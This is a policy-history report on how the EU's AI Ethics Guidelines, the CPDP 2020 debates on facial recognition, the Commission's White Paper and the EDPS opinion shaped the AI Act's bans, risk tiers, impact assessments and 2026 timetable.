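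| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partial match: fair processing, and a recital on discriminatory effects | Match: equality, and profiling as a source of discrimination | Accessible design and participation by those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost no match | Partial match: democracy and solidarity | Environmental effects and future generations |
| Accountability | Close match: controllers must be able to show compliance | Match: responsibility spread across many people | Audits of algorithms and design processes |

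Robustness and environmental well-being draw least on data protection. Engineers and product-safety law have long dealt with robustness, including in machines that process no personal data. The experts added well-being as a heading in the last three months, since it was not among the draft's ten requirements. Some of the content of beneficence may have moved there.

The resemblances in the other rows don't prove that the experts copied anything, because equality and privacy are also in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the experts based their text. Any group starting from the Charter would probably have included both. The absence of the Advisory Group's most distinctive positions is more telling. None of the seven requirements includes its argument against owning data. The experts also added an assessment list of practical questions for developers, which is close to the checklist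 that the Advisory Group had refused to write, although they warned in their draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes".

### Who connected the two groups

Floridi, who sat on both groups, is the most direct link. He also chaired the committee that advised Buttarelli on the public part of the October 2018 conference, according to the EDPS's *Advisory Committee*. Fanny Hidvégi of the campaign group Access Now was on that committee and became one of the 52 experts. According to DataEthics' *EC high level AI expert group publishes first draft of ethics guidelines*, a co-founder of DataEthics was also among the 52, which connects the experts to the CPDP panels of 2017.

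The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the Commission, is a second connection. Van den Hoven belonged to both the EGE and the Advisory Group, and the two bodies held a joint meeting, listed in the EDPS's *Agenda*. The EGE's secretary, Jim Dratwa, moderated the 2018 panel at CPDP. The EGE's March 2018 statement on AI was the expert group's first theoretical input, according to Smuha, and an EGE representative presented it at the group's first meeting. The statement includes sustainability among its principles, so it is a more likely source for the environmental requirement than anything from the EDPS. Smuha mentions neither the Advisory Group nor CPDP in her history of the drafting. Ideas from CPDP could have reached the experts through these people, but Floridi, for example, could equally have brought his from AI4People.

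### Did ethics delay the law?

Critics used the term "ethics-washing" for when companies or governments adopt voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. One such critic, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, represented Europe's universities in the expert group, as EUA's *Artificial intelligence* notes. On the day the Guidelines came out, he described in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* how he had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Members from industry had objected to the term, and the final text lists "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to buy time and hold off effective regulation. He had nevertheless signed the Guidelines and thought them the best in the world on the subject.

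Smuha answered that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and that an expert group cannot make law. This defends the experts but not the Commission, which chose the mandate. Her better argument is that the Guidelines were only half of the group's work. In June 2019 the same experts recommended that the EU consider requiring traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives. The Commission had also never declared a moratorium on new rules, and Mojzesowicz's remarks at CPDP confirm that officials were already considering a law in January.

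On the other hand, the Commission spent the second half of 2019 testing the assessment list with companies and public bodies. Smuha herself praised this as an alternative to "rushing into a regulatory process", though a critic could call it delay. Nobody knows whether the Commission would have proposed a law before April 2021 if it had skipped the Guidelines.

At an October 2019 seminar of the Brussels Privacy Hub, which was not a CPDP event, Daniel Leufer of Access Now called guidelines a good start but never sufficient. Leufer wanted governments to enforce existing law. Smuha agreed that weak enforcement was the real problem, according to Calvi (2019).

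Buttarelli had faced the objection earlier, and his main answer, in his 2018 speech, was that ethics should look beyond compliance without replacing it. He didn't explain in the speech how a maxim would restrain a company that ignored it. The public consultation he ran that summer showed little support for self-regulation. EDPS's *Public Consultation on Digital Ethics* (2018) reports that 86% of the 76 respondents thought public authorities should play a role in governing digital ethics, and that many pointed to companies that put profit first. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they don't represent the public.

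### What became of the Guidelines in the AI Act

Recital 27 of the AI Act refers to the Guidelines by name, lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles, and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted an article applying similar principles to all AI systems, but the final law does not include one.

Several requirements became binding in a narrower form, mainly for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. The Act has articles on data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. A separate article requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Environmental well-being remained largely voluntary. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, one of Metzinger's two examples of red lines. It does not cover the other, autonomous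 weapons, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

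## What did speakers at CPDP 2020 ask of AI law, and what did the White Paper and the AI Act adopt?

Much of the argument at CPDP 2020 was about facial recognition. Some speakers wanted a ban, others wanted clearer rules, and one complained that regulators were not enforcing existing law. The European Commission had considered a temporary ban in a leaked draft of its White Paper on AI but left it out of the published version. The AI Act later restricted live facial recognition by police and required some organisations to assess how their AI systems affect fundamental rights, but its basic structure comes from EU product safety law.

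### The leaked draft

A draft of the White Paper leaked a few days before CPDP, which took place from 22 to 24 January. On 17 January, Stolton (2020) reported in *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'* that the draft contained five options for regulating AI. The Commission was also considering banning both companies and public authorities from using facial recognition in public places for three to five years, which would give it time to work out how to assess the technology's effects. The White Paper came out on 19 February.

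The ban was weaker than the headlines suggested. *EU lawmakers are eyeing risk-based rules for AI, per leaked white paper* (Lomas, 2020) reports that the Commission foresaw exceptions for research and "for security purposes", which might have covered much police use. *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years* (Samsel, 2020) notes that the Commission also called a ban a "far-reaching measure" that could hold the technology back. Stolton thought the plan could interfere with Germany's wish to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, but a broad security exception might have allowed those installations.

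Michael Veale, who co-wrote *Slave to the Algorithm?*, argued in Lomas's article that companies were already largely banned from using facial recognition for surveillance. In his view, the GDPR in practice forbids this unless a member state passes a law allowing it. A French court gave his argument some support on 27 February 2020, when it ruled against two high schools testing facial recognition at their gates. The court found that the pupils' consent did not meet the GDPR's standard and that less intrusive checks were available, according to *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the report of a 2021 workshop.

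CPDP asked in its call for panels whether the GDPR was enough for AI. If Veale was right, it was largely enough for cameras in shops and stadiums, but not for police cameras, which fall under a separate directive.

### The facial-recognition panel

A research group in Grenoble summarised one panel speaker by speaker in *Assessing the Use and Impact of Facial Recognition Technologies (CPDP 2020 Highlights)*. The panel focused on British police forces, and three of its four speakers were British. The United Kingdom left the EU a week later, so the AI Act would never bind those forces.

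Tony Porter, the UK's Surveillance Camera Commissioner, declined to discuss a ban on facial recognition. He thought the police could legitimately use it and had defended South Wales Police in the High Court, which ruled for the force in 2019. But he stressed that the judgment covered only the facts of that case. He thought the law was so unclear that officers could not always tell whether they were acting lawfully, and he wanted clearer legislation and oversight by judges. The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in August 2020, partly because officers had too much discretion over who went on their watch lists.

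Steven Wright of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection authority, described the existing law as demanding. It requires police to assess the risks before they start using facial recognition, and to have strong evidence that it is strictly necessary, balanced and effective in each specific context.

Hannah Couchman of the campaign group Liberty wanted a ban. Couchman argued that even a perfectly accurate system would discriminate, because police would point it more often at people of colour. Surveillance also changes how people behave, and so threatens the right to protest. Couchman cited the 2016 Notting Hill Carnival in London, where police had tested the technology on the crowd.

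David Reichel of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights agreed that accuracy was not the whole problem. He was especially concerned about watch lists. A court can judge whether a search is proportionate if police compare passers-by with a list of twenty wanted murderers, but it hardly can if they use an entire immigration database or a list with no published rules. Reichel asked for independent supervisors and for fundamental-rights impact assessments separate from the GDPR's data protection impact assessments.

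These speakers disagreed about whether safeguards can make the technology acceptable. Testing and judicial approval will reduce the harm if it comes from false matches and careless watch lists, but not if it comes from the police being able to identify everyone at a demonstration. In that case, better accuracy may make the harm worse.

### Calls for prohibition and enforcement

The American law professor Woodrow Hartzog told another CPDP audience that facial recognition "really is different" and urged a permanent ban. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, warned that illegal practices were taking hold because regulators failed to enforce the GDPR. Both accounts come from EPIC, which was itself campaigning for a ban. Schrems's complaint also applies to a new AI law, which would do little without enforcement.

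Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who had succeeded Buttarelli as EDPS, closed the conference on 24 January. Wiewiórowski (2020), in *CPDP 2020*, called facial recognition the "leitmotif" of the week and said that his office was among the authorities now echoing calls for a moratorium or a ban in public places. He wanted people to "stop dealing with abstractions like 'AI'" and examine what particular uses of data do to people, especially the most vulnerable. He said authorities should then start to prohibit unfair or harmful practices. Automated recognition of faces, gait or fingerprints in public, he suggested, "may well be a good place to start".

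CPDP had raised a similar doubt in its call for panels by asking whether AI was the right framework. Meanwhile, the Commission was preparing a law on AI in general.

Other sessions had less to do with the White Paper or the AI Act. CDSL, a research group at VUB, hosted a panel on whether AI should have legal personality, as companies do, which the AI Act does not grant. In *The Future Is Now* (2020), the think tank Future of Privacy Forum announced panels on self-driving cars and transport rules, and a machine learning class for policymakers.

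### What the Commission proposed in the White Paper

The Commission consulted the EDPS on the draft on 29 January, five days after the closing speech, and received informal comments. The EDPS could therefore officially repeat the conference's demands before publication, but the Commission dropped the ban. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) linked this decision to objections from various stakeholders after the leak.

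At a press conference before publication, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, described the new position as "let's pause and figure out" when, if ever, to authorise remote facial recognition, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commissioner argues facial recognition tech breaches EU data protection rules*. In the published text, the Commission promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places, but did not require anyone to pause.

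Its main proposal was a law for high-risk AI. A system would normally have to meet two conditions:

- the organisation uses it in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector; and
- the particular use is itself likely to create significant risks.

Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but usually fail the second. A bank's loan software could meet the second, since a refusal can seriously affect the applicant, but the new rules would not cover it unless legislators put finance on the list of sectors. The Commission allowed for exceptions, and would always treat recruitment software and remote biometric identification as high-risk.

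The requirements for high-risk systems drew on the expert group's Ethics Guidelines. Developers would have to train their systems on sufficiently broad and representative data, keep records, explain what the systems can and cannot do, and make them accurate and robust. Human oversight could vary with the use. The Commission suggested that only a person should reject an application for social security benefits, but software could reject a credit-card application if a person could review it afterwards. Remote biometric identification would have additional rules. For systems below high risk, the Commission proposed only a voluntary quality label.

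### The EDPS's objections

In an opinion of 29 June 2020, the EDPS (2020) questioned whether the Commission had shown that a new law was necessary. The Commission had written that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The EDPS replied that the GDPR covers all three wherever someone processes personal data.

The opinion identifies one real gap in data-protection law, which mainly protects individuals and so may not help when predictive software gradually turns a neighbourhood into a heavily policed area. No single resident can easily show that the software discriminated against them. The EDPS wanted any AI law to protect groups and society as well as individuals. CPDP's call for panels had raised the same problem.

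The other objections concerned the design of the law. The EDPS found the two-part test too narrow and wanted the sector to be used only as a sign that a system needs assessment. It regretted that the Commission had not mentioned DPIAs and proposed an impact assessment for every planned use of AI. Where no personal data were involved, the organisation would identify the fundamental rights at stake, estimate the risks to them, choose measures to reduce those risks, and weigh the benefits against the harm. It would publish at least the main findings where possible.

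The EDPS also repeated Wiewiórowski's January request in firmer terms. It supported a moratorium on automated recognition of people in public spaces, extended the list of features to include DNA, voice and keystrokes, and added that some uses should be illegal from the outset.

### Two ideas of risk

The opinion contrasts the "layered" GDPR with the Commission's "all or nothing" approach. Under the GDPR, processing personal data always carries some risk, so basic duties always apply, and further ones, such as a DPIA, are added when the risk is high. The White Paper's new duties would apply only when the risk is high.

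The laws also differ in who judges the risk. The GDPR leaves much of this to the controller, which troubled Claudia Quelle. In *The ‘Risk Revolution’ in EU Data Protection Law* (Quelle, 2017), a chapter in the book of the 2017 conference, she argued that lawmakers cannot tell controllers to adjust their measures to the risk and also maintain that the controllers' legal obligations stay the same. Controllers end up second-guessing the law in each case. People's own rights do not fit this approach, because they apply in full even when the risk is low. A republished version of the chapter, *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* (Quelle, 2018), gives the example of a commuter who demands her travel data from a train operator just so that her employer will reimburse her. The operator must answer, however harmless its processing is.

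The Commission's approach avoids part of Quelle's problem, because legislators decide in advance which uses to list as high-risk. But a harmful use outside the list gets no extra protection, a gap that the EDPS criticised.

The GDPR concerns risk "to the rights and freedoms" of people, and lawyers disagree about how much that phrase covers. Katerina Demetzou interpreted its scope in a chapter of CPDP's *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 12*, the book of the 2019 conference. Yordanka Ivanova wrote about the role of the fundamental right to data protection in a world of algorithms, in the 2020 volume edited by Leenes and colleagues. If risk means interference with rights rather than just malfunction, a facial recognition camera that never misidentifies anyone can still be high-risk, because accurate identification can itself interfere with people's rights.

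| | GDPR | White Paper | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is high-risk | Mostly the controller, with some cases fixed by law | Legislators, by sector and use | Legislators, mainly by use |
| Duties below high risk | Basic duties for all processing of personal data | None that are new, only a voluntary label | Few, mainly on transparency |
| Prohibited uses | Biometric identification and some automated decisions, with exceptions | None that are new | A list of banned practices |

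### Three ideas in the AI Act

In April 2021, the Commission proposed prohibiting police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. One covered suspects in 32 categories of crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police would need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Legislators kept this structure in Article 5 of the AI Act but shortened the list of crimes and raised the threshold to four years. The other two exceptions are for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, and for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. Each member state decides whether to allow any of the three exceptions.

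This result is closest to what Porter and Wright wanted, with clearer law, outside approval and a test of strict necessity. Couchman and Hartzog did not get their ban. Only the GDPR governs whether shops and stadiums may use live recognition, and police may still search recorded footage for a face, subject to other rules. The leaked draft had almost the opposite emphasis, since it would have stopped companies and might have exempted the police.

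Participants in the 2021 workshop, which Microsoft co-organised, discussed why the Commission had rejected a full ban. They pointed out that member states, not the EU, are responsible for national security and mainly responsible for public order. In the consultation on the White Paper, France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had also defended some public-security uses.

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The European Parliament insisted on adding this duty during the negotiations. Article 27 of the Act applies it to public bodies and companies providing public services when they use most kinds of high-risk AI, and to organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. For example, a bank must describe how it will use its credit-scoring system, whom the system may affect and harm, how staff will oversee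 it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the supervising authority of the results.

Reichel had asked for such an assessment to be separate from the DPIA. Article 27 only partly separates them, because an organisation that has done a DPIA can build on it. The article is also narrower than the EDPS's proposal. Most private employers that use recruitment software are exempt, and nobody has to weigh the benefits against the harm or publish the whole assessment.

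The AI Act sets rules by risk tier. It bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems in detail, imposes transparency duties on certain others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The most likely model for these tiers is a scheme that Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended in October 2019, three months before the conference, with five levels ranging from no regulation to a complete ban. The European Commission cited the scheme in the White Paper, and the EDPS recommended the scheme's ban on systems with "an untenable potential for harm".

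Legislators dropped the two-part test. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses directly, including credit scoring, so the bank's software is covered whatever its sector. Providers may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, which brings back some of the self-assessment that worried Quelle. They cannot do so if the system profiles people, and the Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling.

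### The debt to product-safety law

EU law requires manufacturers of toys, lifts and medical devices to show that a product meets safety requirements before they sell it, a process called "conformity assessment". In the White Paper, the Commission proposed using these procedures for high-risk AI where they already existed and creating similar ones elsewhere. The Act follows this plan. A provider tests and documents its system, declares that it complies and affixes the same CE mark that toys carry. Market-surveillance authorities can inspect the system later. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, but an outside body must assess remote biometric identification systems unless the provider applies recognised technical standards in full.

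This method suits defects that laboratory tests can detect, such as a high error rate for dark-skinned women. It is less suited to the harms that Reichel and Couchman described, which depend on where police put a camera and whose faces they search for. The provider cannot know either of these when it sells the system. The Commission accepted in the White Paper that risks to fundamental rights depend on context, so it suggested later checks.

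The EDPS had feared that a conformity assessment and a DPIA could reach different conclusions about the same system. The Act keeps both assessments. Organisations that use a high-risk system must draw on the provider's information for their DPIA, but a CE mark does not prove that their use complies with the GDPR.

### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay was needed so that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities could be ready first.

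| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5, including the limits on live biometric identification by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to make sure people know they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; postponed duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 |
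| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules in all but the last two rows apply now. The delay also covers the general duty in Article 27, so a bank does not have to assess its scoring system's effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act until December 2027. It may already need a DPIA under the GDPR. Police already have to complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they use live facial recognition under one of the exceptions, because Article 5 itself requires it.
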